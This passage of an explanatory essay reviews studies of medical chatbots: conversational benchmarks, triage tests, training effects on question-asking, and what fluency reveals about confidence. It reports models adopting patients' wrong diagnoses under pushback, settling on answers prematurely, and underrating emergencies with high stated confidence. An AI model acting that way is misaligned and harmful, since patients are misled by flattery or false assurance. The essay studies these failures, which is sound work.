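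Still, the experiment overstates the effect of history-taking. GLM requested markedly more investigations than any other model, and its transcripts included its own written readings of scans and other images. A weaker model given these transcripts gets test results and some interpretation as well as better questions.

GPT-6 Luna recovered about 9 of its 37 lost points when given GLM's interview, and it is also unclear what explains the other 28 or so. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that GLM, too, left evidence uncollected. But the full case can include a biopsy result that nearly establishes the diagnosis. Some of the cases, which go back to 1992, may have been in the models' training data, which would help most when a model sees the whole case. Some of the 28 points could also be integration loss over a long transcript. The study didn't include a tidy summary of each interview, which would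 have settled that last possibility.

A third benchmark comes closer to the situation of a patient using a chatbot at home. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 1,387 cases, first with a structured record of the case and then in conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation. GPT-4o dropped from 67% to 32%. Of the questions it asked, 97% were relevant, but together they covered only 10% of the record.

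Kimi-K2.5 had the highest conversational accuracy, 42%, even though it covered just 14% of the record, so coverage alone didn't decide the outcome. The headache calculation suggests why this can happen, since a single answer about onset fills only one line of a record but changes the odds ninefold.

Not every model does worse in conversation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation than with a written intake summary, while DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 34.5 points lower, falling from 63.9% to 29.4%. The summary held the complaint, history, medicines, allergies and family history. In the interactive version, the models could also call software tools, which may have supplied facts missing from the summary. Even so, both models worked under the same rules and only one did worse, so a large loss in conversation isn't inevitable for language models.

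### Listing the alternatives

A model that can't draw up a good differential diagnosis has a poor basis for choosing its questions. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) examined this skill among others. The study used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to test 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The models received each case in stages, and at every stage they answered questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis or the treatment.

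The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where their failure rate often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, which would be premature closure, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The 80% failure rate on differential questions is compatible with lists that are mostly right, because the questions were "select all that apply" and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. For example, a model that judged each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time. On the study's measure of accuracy, the gap between differential and final-diagnosis questions was about 21 points, which is substantial but less dramatic than the 80% failure rate.

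Some of that gap would appear with human candidates too, because a final diagnosis is easier once test results are available. The study had no human comparison. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off, and a single medical student scored each response.

No model had to question a patient in this study, so it can't show that a poor differential leads to missed questions. It does show a weakness that exists before any conversation begins. A model that leaves bleeding off its list of possible causes of a headache has no particular reason to ask about onset.

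### When members of the public supply the facts

Simulated patients answer whatever the model asks, whereas real people start with what seems important to them and may word it badly. Accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the least and the most educated simulated patients when Mohamed and colleagues kept the facts of each case fixed and changed only how the patient talked.

The University of Oxford led the largest test with human users, a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the publisher's news release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in the UK worked on medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members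 used whatever they normally would at home.

| | Condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did no worse than the chatbot users. People who used search engines may even have been better at naming the condition, at over 40% compared with about 35%. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, described that difference as statistically meaningful in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

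Two of the participants had the same scenario, a bleed of the kind in the headache calculation. Both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in the light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other called it a "terrible headache" and didn't mention how it started. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how GPT-4o suggested that this participant had a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and over-the-counter pain relief. This was close to the advice in the invented case.

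GPT-4o made both kinds of mistake in that second reply. It didn't ask about onset, and it didn't act on the stiff neck, a red flag the user had volunteered.

About half of the mistakes appeared to be user error, according to The Star, because people left out relevant symptoms or gave too little information. That estimate probably rests on a small sample, since the researchers inspected 30 conversations by hand.

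The term "user error" also understates the chatbot's role in these mistakes. One participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones. A doctor would have asked where it hurt, and the participant could have answered from the written scenario. Nearly every fact that users left out was one the model hadn't asked for, so these mistakes can't be attributed neatly to one or the other. Andrew Bean, the lead author, argues that the burden shouldn't fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

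Better questions would probably have prevented many of the errors in that half, but they would have helped less with the rest. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. Tests with simulated patients can't reveal these failures between the chatbot's reply and the person's decision, because simulated patients never have to decide what to do.

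A perfect interview would have helped the chatbots much more in naming the condition than in judging how soon the person needed care. Even with the complete scenario, they chose the wrong course of action in almost 44% of cases, and adding a human user raised that error rate only to about 56%. The error rate for diagnosis rose from 5% to more than 65%.

The trial has two limits. First, the participants were acting, and people in real pain may describe it more or less fully. Still, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, also found that users may leave out context without meaning to, which can lead to misleading replies. Second, the chatbots were those of late 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which is encouraging, although the figure doesn't show whether they ask the right one.

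### Urgency when the facts are all there

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how it judges urgency. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered an opinion on how serious the problem was, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

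The AI chose a less urgent level than the doctors had set in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It rated clearly non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were in 65% of responses, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 52% comes from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In separate tests of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

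The prompt supplied the facts and ruled out clarifying questions, so these errors didn't come from failing to ask for information. In the asthma case with test results, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure.

Extra facts could even make the responses worse. When a message gave only the symptoms of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 responses included a banner with a crisis line. None did when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

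The main published criticism is of the test's format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models. With the original prompt, the models rated the four emergency vignettes as less than an emergency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21%.

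Much of the difference came from sorting free-text answers into categories. Every free-text answer counted as an error still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. As instructed, the graders scored only the main recommendation and ignored the conditional advice to go to the emergency department.

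An answer of that kind leaves the patient to do the calculation from the headache case. The decisive fact is missing, so the model gives separate advice for "yes" and "no". About 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on missing information, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Conditional advice works if the patient understands what it depends on, can check that, and then acts on the advice.

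Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and the models wrote new answers for each format, so part of the difference may come from the advice rather than the scoring. Still, their criticism makes 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. The asthma result is more reliable, since the version with symptoms alone usually received a rating below "emergency" in every format. However, the physician who reviewed the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

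Neither study let the conversation continue. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one where the model can ask its questions, receive scripted answers and only then decide how urgent the case is.

A model's stated confidence gives the patient little warning when its answer is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where each message contained all the facts needed, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency.

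## Why language models can talk well without asking enough

A model learns both how to sound like a doctor and when to ask a question through the same training, but that training helps far more with sounding like a doctor.

### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from text that includes medical textbooks, patient leaflets and health forums, so it picks up the professional register. Much of this text was written to explain medicine to readers who can't reply. Someone writing a leaflet on migraine, for example, doesn't have to find out whether the reader has the condition.

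Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies to requests. Then, in preference tuning, people or another model compare two replies to the same message, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

Suppose a rater sees two replies to the woman with the headache. One expresses sympathy, explains migraine and recommends a dark room and ibuprofen. The other asks only whether the pain reached full strength within a minute. The first reply looks complete, while the question is more valuable only because of her answer and the advice that would follow, which the rater doesn't see. This standard procedure therefore doesn't directly reward the chatbot for information it would have obtained by asking.

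*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) offers this explanation as speculation. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) had already found some evidence for it. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preferred and rejected replies, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on those pairs mildly discourages a model from asking questions.

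They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten copies at intervals during fine-tuning and ten more during preference tuning. Each copy then wrote the supporter's next message at every point in real emotional-support conversations. Fine-tuning had no measurable effect on how closely the timing of the model's questions matched that of human supporters. During preference tuning the match got steadily worse, with a correlation of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifying ones. Follow-up questions appeared in about 20% of the model's messages after fine-tuning and 16% after preference tuning, compared with 28% of the human supporters' messages. Clarifying questions stayed below 1% throughout, so the change was in their timing rather than their number.

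This cause has been demonstrated only in small models from 2023, outside medicine. It plausibly also explains why current chatbots ask too few questions, but that is unproven because the companies behind them don't publish their full training methods.

Developers can also change a model's manner without improving its content. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) told models to answer medical questions with more empathy. GPT-5's answers became easier to read by up to almost seven school grades, but the models' content did not get significantly closer to what physicians had written.

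### What a question is worth

Every question takes up time and some of the patient's patience, so a good interviewer has to choose. One way to value a question is by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis:

Information gain = H(D) − Σ P(y) × H(D | y)

Here D is the diagnosis, y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) uses an equivalent measure to choose laboratory tests and scans.

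But a patient can be harmed by a bad decision even when the diagnosis is nearly certain. A better measure is therefore how much the answer should improve the decision. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea, which comes from decision theory, to language models that must choose between asking and acting:

Net value = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a) − cost of asking

Here a is an action, such as resting at home or going to hospital. EU(a) is its expected utility, or how well things turn out on average, and EU(a | y) is its expected utility once the patient has given answer y. Each "max" picks the best action available. The formula takes how well the patient would do if the system heard the answer before choosing, then subtracts both how well the patient would do if it chose now and the cost of asking. A question has no value if no possible answer would change the action.

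In the earlier headache calculation, 20 of 1,000 people had a bleed, and 116 reported a sudden onset, including 18 of the 20. Here, an unneeded hospital trip counts as 1 unit of harm and a bleed left at home counts as 40, an invented figure. If nobody is asked about sudden onset, keeping everyone at home causes 800 units of harm and sending everyone to hospital causes 980, so staying home is the better advice. If everyone is asked, the 116 who report a sudden onset go to hospital, which causes 98 units of harm from unneeded trips, and the rest stay home, which causes 80 units from the two missed bleeds. Asking cuts the expected harm from 800 units to 178.

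A harmless headache is the most likely diagnosis whatever the patient answers. Even after a "yes", the chance of a bleed is only 16%. A test that scored only the most likely diagnosis would therefore give no credit for asking the question.

Information gain also undervalues the question about onset. It yields about 0.05 bits, the unit of entropy, out of a possible 1 for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the harmless headaches divide evenly into migraine and tension headache, and another question tells them apart 80% of the time. That question yields about 0.27 bits, more than five times as much. But it doesn't help with this decision, because the advice for both conditions is to rest at home. Asking about a rare but dangerous condition is worthwhile because the answer can occasionally prevent a great deal of harm.

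Asking the question is useful only if a missed bleed is between about five and 441 times as bad as an unneeded trip to hospital. If it is less bad than that, nobody should go, whatever they answer, and if it is worse, even the people who say "no" should go.

### Knowing what to ask

A study led from Stanford suggests that when a model leaves out a question, the reason is usually not a lack of the medical knowledge needed to recognize that the answer matters.

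Stanford's specialists answer written queries from family doctors and have written templates listing the facts each kind of query should include. In *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six models the name of a specialty and a condition and had them write the template. They tuned the prompts on 20 of the 145 expert templates and tested the models on the other 125. The best model, OpenAI's o3, covered 92.2% of the experts' items, but its lists were 2.58 times as long as the experts'.

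The researchers then used a model again to rank the items on each list by importance, and cut the list to the length of the expert's. o3's coverage fell to 60.4%. Picking items at random from its own lists would have given roughly 36%, so the ranking was much better than chance, but the cut still lost about a third of what o3 had covered. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, covered only 78.2% at full length but kept 69.5% after the cut. In psychiatry, o3 retained 36%.

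The experts' lists are an imperfect guide to what matters. When specialists reviewed o3's templates for 20 new topics, they judged about 18 items per template necessary, but the original templates averaged eight. Stanford had told its template writers to allow for busy colleagues, so some of the items o3 added were probably useful. The templates are also for one doctor writing to another. No patient was involved, and no model had to choose its next question based on an answer.

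Still, when a model that can list over 90% of what a specialist wants to know fails to ask about past illnesses, poor prioritizing is a more plausible explanation than lack of knowledge, since a chat has room for only a few questions. Something similar happens in software engineering, where *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5's questions about bug reports were valid but concentrated on less important details.

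Models also answer messages that they can identify as unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

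That gap is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their success came from a general readiness to say "ambiguous" when prompted. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the result fits a distinction that *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) draws between a model's confidence in a diagnosis and its policy on whether to answer. A model can have low confidence and answer anyway because its policy favors being responsive. If that is happening here, better medical knowledge wouldn't fix the problem.

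### Early answers, lost threads and agreement

Researchers have proposed several other causes. Most of them have good evidence behind them as causes of something, though not always of missing questions.

Published recipes for training language models use mostly single exchanges, each with one request and one reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reply late in a conversation with its reply to the same request in isolation. If the conversation made no difference, each would win half the time. For a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, the late reply won only 30.1% of the time, and 42.9% after the model was trained on 10,000 additional multi-turn conversations. Lack of practice therefore does harm performance in conversation. But every request in the test made sense on its own, so the model didn't need to ask anything. The same lack of practice could plausibly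 also make models ask fewer questions, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The term "premature closure" describes a model's failure to ask a needed question more than it explains it, but experiments show how strong the tendency is and what triggers it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on health messages that physicians had judged to need more context. When nothing in the message sounded dangerous, the models gave inappropriate guidance in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of cases. When the message sounded urgent, they did so in 5% to 36%. Language models scored the responses, but the pattern matches the smaller set of cases in which chatbots asked about danger mainly after the patient had hinted at it.

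The earlier finding by Fang and colleagues that models did worse when they could answer early shows that early commitment causes wrong first answers. Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. When a result appeared on the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75% of cases. When the same result appeared on the fifth turn, only 14% of first answers came on that turn. Because the experiment supplied the facts automatically, it doesn't show how many questions a model that waited longer to answer would have asked.

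**Losing track of the conversation.** *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance on six general tasks fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived over several turns. Most of the drop came from unreliability, since models that made an early mistake rarely recovered. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) interprets the drop differently, noting that the simulated users in the original study never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clear recovered much of the lost performance.

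Losing track of the conversation seems to be a minor cause of missed questions in medicine, because integration loss has become small in newer models. Accuracy held up even when Fang and colleagues spread an exam case over 16 turns and asked for the diagnosis only at the end. Poor tracking also can't explain why a chatbot leaves a question out of its first reply, when the conversation has only just begun. It may explain why some systems repeat questions.

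Language models sometimes agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 full cases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted these close diagnoses less often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

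Patients who expressed doubt without naming any disease changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of those who pushed a theory. This suggests the models were reacting to disagreement itself. *ROUNDS* (2026) likewise found that models abandoned correct diagnoses after receiving outside opinions that contained no new evidence.

These experiments therefore show that agreement can change a model's diagnosis. It may plausibly affect history-taking too, but the experiments didn't test this because they scored diagnoses and didn't count questions. For example, if a patient writes that he has probably pulled a muscle, a model that accepts his theory may be less likely to ask about blood clots. A direct test would give a model the same symptoms with and without the patient's theory and compare the questions it asks.

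### Training models to ask

If rating single replies discourages questions, rating replies by how the conversation turns out should encourage them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three small models on general-knowledge questions. A simulated user answered each clarifying question, and the researchers labeled the model's first reply by whether the final answer was right. These labels improved answer scores by 4 to 5% compared with standard labels. A related version improved the models' judgment of when to ask by 3%. These results directly support the single-turn explanation, but the gains are small, so other causes could still explain much of the problem.

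The most informative medical experiment is Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, which gives credit to individual questions, including ones the model never asks. At a given point in a simulated consultation, the model drafts four replies that can each contain a question. A simulated patient with access to the full case answers all of the questions, though only one exchange becomes part of the consultation. A separate model then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer, which serves as the question's score, u. The credit for each question is

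Credit = (u − average u) / standard deviation of u

so training encourages questions that beat the average of the group and discourages the rest. The model also gets a reward for a correct final diagnosis.

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Questions per consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example dialogues | 49.5% | 1.46 |
| Adding a reward for the final diagnosis | 58.7% | 2.25 |
| Adding credit for each question as well | 63.1% | 1.51 |

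The fully trained model gained almost 14 points over the starting model while asking about the same number of questions. Some of that gain comes from better use of the answers, because the reward for the final diagnosis trains the model both to ask questions and to use the answers. A closer comparison used three of the four test sets and gave every version the same number of complete practice consultations per case. Accuracy was 49.4% with the final reward alone, 54.2% with credit for the questions asked, and 59.6% with credit for unasked questions too. Training on the value of questions works, at least for one small model (Qwen3-8B) facing simulated patients and multiple-choice answers, but on one of the four test sets, adding credit for questions improved accuracy by only 0.2 points over the final reward alone.

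One and a half questions is also far from a full history. The method rewards the probability of the correct diagnosis and ignores harm, so mistaking a bleed for a migraine counts no more than mistaking a tension headache for a migraine. It also doesn't reward a red-flag question when the expected "no" leaves the diagnosis unchanged. To reward better decisions, developers would need cases that specify how harmful each wrong action would be.

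Telling a model to ask more questions is easier but cruder. Shaikh and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-3.5, and the share of its messages containing a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. The timing of its follow-up questions improved somewhat, but it still didn't ask clarifying questions where people had. Handler and colleagues told their models to seek clarification when context was missing, among other safety instructions. Premature closure fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points across ordinary health questions. The models did not start asking unnecessary questions when a message already contained enough information.

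*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Its training method rewards models separately for choosing when to ask and for asking something useful. Models can also fail by asking too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which penalizes models for each extra turn, gave K2-Think V2 a strongly negative score even though it often reached the right answer.

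A model must also judge when it has enough information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) found that the choice of additional clinical facts given to a Qwen model changed how often it made a diagnosis on its own, without a corresponding improvement in how often it was right. A system could therefore learn to ask excellent questions and still stop asking too soon.

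## What fluency reveals about a clinician's confidence, and about a model's

A chatbot can sound sure of a diagnosis when it has asked too little to support one. A common explanation of why this misleads people is that doctors hesitate when they are out of their depth, so patients have learned to take fluent speech as a sign that the speaker is confident and probably right. On this account, they then wrongly apply that lesson to a machine that speaks fluently all the time.

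A doctor's fluency can help a patient judge whether the doctor is right only if doctors speak less fluently when they are less confident and are less confident when they are wrong. Both are partly true, but each connection is weak, and a patient listening to a doctor relies on both at once.

### From fluency to confidence

Outside medicine, people who are less sure of an answer take longer to give it and stumble more. *Disfluencies as Extra-Propositional Indicators of Cognitive Processing* (Womack, McCoy and colleagues, 2012) cites two experiments from the 1990s with this result. The stumbles include silences, false starts and filled pauses such as "um" and "uh".

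Doctors seem to do the same, at least in role play. *The pragmatics of diagnostic uncertainty* analyzed 16 acted consultations. In those linked to a diagnostic error, the clinicians showed doubt indirectly, through hesitations, false starts and long introductory phrases, and relied heavily on the evidence when they gave the diagnosis. According to the study, patients may not recognize these signals as doubt. But the analysts inferred the doubt from the way the clinicians spoke, so the study isn't independent evidence that hesitant clinicians felt less sure.

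A better test is to ask doctors how sure they are and then check whether their speech reveals it. Bullard, Alm and colleagues (2014), in *Towards multimodal modeling of physicians’ diagnostic confidence and self-awareness using medical narratives*, did this with 29 dermatologists. Each talked through 30 pictures of skin conditions, giving a diagnosis for each and a percentage for how certain they were. The researchers also tracked their eye movements, and ended up with 632 usable recordings. They counted confidence at or above the median of 70% as high and the rest as low, then trained a program to tell the two apart.

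Always guessing "high" would have been right for 56% of the recordings, while a program using only the speech was right for about 69%. Adding eye movements raised the program's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The most useful clues in the speech were the length of the silences, the length of the whole description and the speaking rate.

So dermatologists' speech contains only a little information about their confidence. The program measured silences exactly, while a patient has to judge them by ear. The dermatologists were also describing a picture for a recording, whereas a doctor facing a worried patient has reasons to sound confident that are unrelated to the diagnosis.

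Hesitation can also be a sign of expertise. Womack and colleagues, from the same research group as Bullard, recorded 16 dermatologists describing skin images to a silent student, and analyzed 707 of the descriptions. Experienced doctors used an average of 6.3 filled pauses, such as "um", per description, and trainees used 1.9. The experienced doctors also talked for longer, but that explains only part of the difference, because filled pauses made up 8% of their words compared with 4% for the trainees. Filled and silent pauses were both slightly more common in more accurate descriptions, but the trend was too weak to predict which descriptions were right.

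Womack and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors noticed more in each image and had more possibilities to consider. A listener who took "um" as a sign of ignorance would have preferred the trainees. But there were only four trainees, and they may just have been people who rarely say "um". Womack and colleagues also didn't ask the doctors how confident they were. Their study shows that pauses can reflect something other than doubt, which is compatible with Bullard's finding that they partly reflect doubt.

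Slow answers are similarly ambiguous. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), 68 students, residents and qualified dermatologists chose diagnoses for 50 images. Quick answers were the most accurate among qualified dermatologists, but not among residents. A long delay may therefore be a warning sign in a specialist but mean little in a trainee. The test was multiple choice, so an expert who recognized the condition could answer at once. Womack's doctors had to explain their thinking, and a doctor with more to explain has more places to pause.

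Speech habits also vary widely. One of Womack's dermatologists used 211 filled pauses and another used 581, over at most 50 images each. A patient who has known a doctor for years might notice an unusual hesitation, but a new patient has nothing to compare it with.

Some causes of halting speech have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A doctor with a stammer may be certain and still block on a word. A doctor working in a second language may know the disease but have to search for its everyday name, and an unfamiliar accent can make fluent speech sound less fluent. Among the Japanese medical students who took histories in English, marks for fluency were almost unrelated to how complete the histories were. It is just as easy to read too much into fluent speech. A doctor who explains migraine several times a week will probably explain it smoothly to a patient who has something else.

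### From confidence to being right

Researchers judge confidence by its calibration and its resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. For example, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes a physician who expects 10% of their initial diagnoses to be wrong and is wrong 10% of the time. Resolution is how much higher confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones. A doctor who is 70% sure of every diagnosis and right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no resolution. Resolution matters more to a patient with a single diagnosis, because without it the doctor's confidence doesn't help show whether that diagnosis is right.

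In one well-known experiment, doctors were almost as confident on harder cases as on easier ones, although they were far less accurate. *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* (Meyer and Singh, 2016) draws on this earlier study by the same group, which gave 118 US internists two easier written cases and two harder ones. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

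Four cases are too few to generalize to a whole profession, but the same pattern appears in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, where participants judged seven cases. They were right 70% of the time on the easiest case, with an average confidence of 7.2 out of 10, and 35% of the time on the hardest, with an average confidence of 6.3.

Misplaced confidence may also affect what doctors ask. More confident internists requested fewer additional tests, and Meyer and Singh propose that overconfident doctors also cut short their questions about history and symptoms. They were commenting on an experiment in which family doctors interviewed simulated patients with possible lung cancer. The doctors often failed to ask about important symptoms that the patients hadn't volunteered, even with no particular time limit. Meyer and Singh's hypothesis about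 overconfidence describes the same premature closure that researchers have found in language models.

A 2005 study by Charles Friedman and colleagues found a closer connection between confidence and accuracy. *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) describes how students, residents and experienced internists diagnosed difficult cases and then rated whether they would seek help. The researchers treated not needing help as confidence. Confidence matched correctness in 64% of the experienced internists' cases and 63% of the residents'. When the two didn't match, it was more often because the doctor doubted a correct diagnosis than because the doctor was sure of a wrong one. The match was highest among students, at 78%, because the cases were far too hard for them and they knew it.

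The most relevant recent study, *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025), tested 52 French family doctors, emergency doctors and neurologists on 60 written headache cases, half of which contained at least one red flag. For each case, the doctors decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours and rated their confidence on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

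On average, the doctors were 87.5% confident and right 78.6% of the time, so they were overconfident, but less so than in the study of internists. They were also more confident when they were right, and the researchers conclude that doctors have relatively good insight into their own accuracy. But the median difference in confidence was only four percentage points. Doctors' confidence averaged 87.7% when they correctly judged that a headache wasn't urgent, and 84.2% when they made the same judgment but missed a red flag. A patient probably couldn't hear that difference in the doctor's voice.

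The doctors were also about as confident on the cases they found hardest as on the others. In the typical case with a single red flag, only 58% of them chose correctly, compared with about 87% when there were no red flags or several.

### Comparing cases and comparing doctors

Confidence is a better guide to which cases a doctor finds hard than to which doctors are good. In the study by Bullard and colleagues, the dermatologists had a median confidence of 90 to 100% on the three images they were most confident about, and all of them diagnosed those images correctly. On the three images they were least confident about, their median confidence was 45 to 50%, and 0 to 35% of them were right. But the three most confident dermatologists were right in 41 to 53% of cases, compared with 37 to 48% for the three least confident.

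Lakhlifi and colleagues likewise found no correlation between doctors' average confidence and their accuracy. *Periodontal precision*, a study of gum disease diagnosis, did find a moderate correlation (0.36) across about 300 dentists and dental students. That still leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in accuracy unexplained. A group that includes students also probably varies more in ability than a group of qualified doctors.

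Patients usually want to compare doctors. They may conclude that a doctor who reassured them is better than one who left them uneasy, when the second may simply express less confidence about everything.

A doctor can also be confident about what to do while unsure of the diagnosis. In *My confidence in the diagnosis is low*, Sloane, Matin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 physicians about cases where they had felt very sure or not so sure. The physicians' confidence in their approach could stay high while the diagnosis remained quite uncertain. A doctor seeing the woman with the headache might have no idea whether she has a bleed but be certain that she needs a scan. That doctor would have good reason to sound assured, but the patient could mistake the assurance for confidence in a diagnosis.

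### What a patient could learn from a doctor's fluency

Friedman's experienced internists were right in half of their cases. A rough calculation from the percentages in Today's Hospitalist suggests that, in 1,000 such cases, the internists would be confident and right in about 270, confident and wrong in 130, doubtful and right in 230, and doubtful and wrong in 370.

Suppose a patient has to infer a doctor's confidence from the doctor's speech and is right 69% of the time, as Bullard's program was.

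| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is confident | 270 | 130 | 68% |
| Doctor is doubtful | 230 | 370 | 38% |
| Doctor sounds confident | 258 | 204 | 56% |
| Doctor sounds doubtful | 242 | 296 | 45% |

In this example, grouping diagnoses by the doctor's real confidence gives a 30-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the groups, compared with 11 points when grouping them by how fluently the doctor talks. A fluent doctor is wrong 44% of the time.

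The calculation combines two studies with different doctors and tasks, and it assumes that speech is related to accuracy only through confidence. If expert doctors pause more because they consider more possibilities, the real difference could be smaller than 11 points. Bullard and colleagues also tried to predict confidence and correctness together from speech and eye movements. Their program put 53% of new recordings in the correct one of four groups, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common group. This is consistent with a doctor's manner carrying some information, but too little for a patient to rely on.

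### What a model's wording carries

A chatbot's written reply has no involuntary hesitation. The text may appear slowly because the system is busy or the answer is long, but the patient can't tell from the delay whether the diagnosis is doubtful. If a spoken version says "um", its developers designed or trained it to sound that way.

A model can still write "this may be" or "I'm not certain", and these phrases could in principle reflect how likely it is to be right. But models learn hedges from medical prose, where hedging is conventional, and developers can require them. For example, when Google tested AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text, at a Boston clinic, the developers had it present all its diagnoses tentatively, with disclaimers, as possibilities to discuss with a doctor. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant patients couldn't tell from the tentative wording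 how confident AMIE was in any particular diagnosis.

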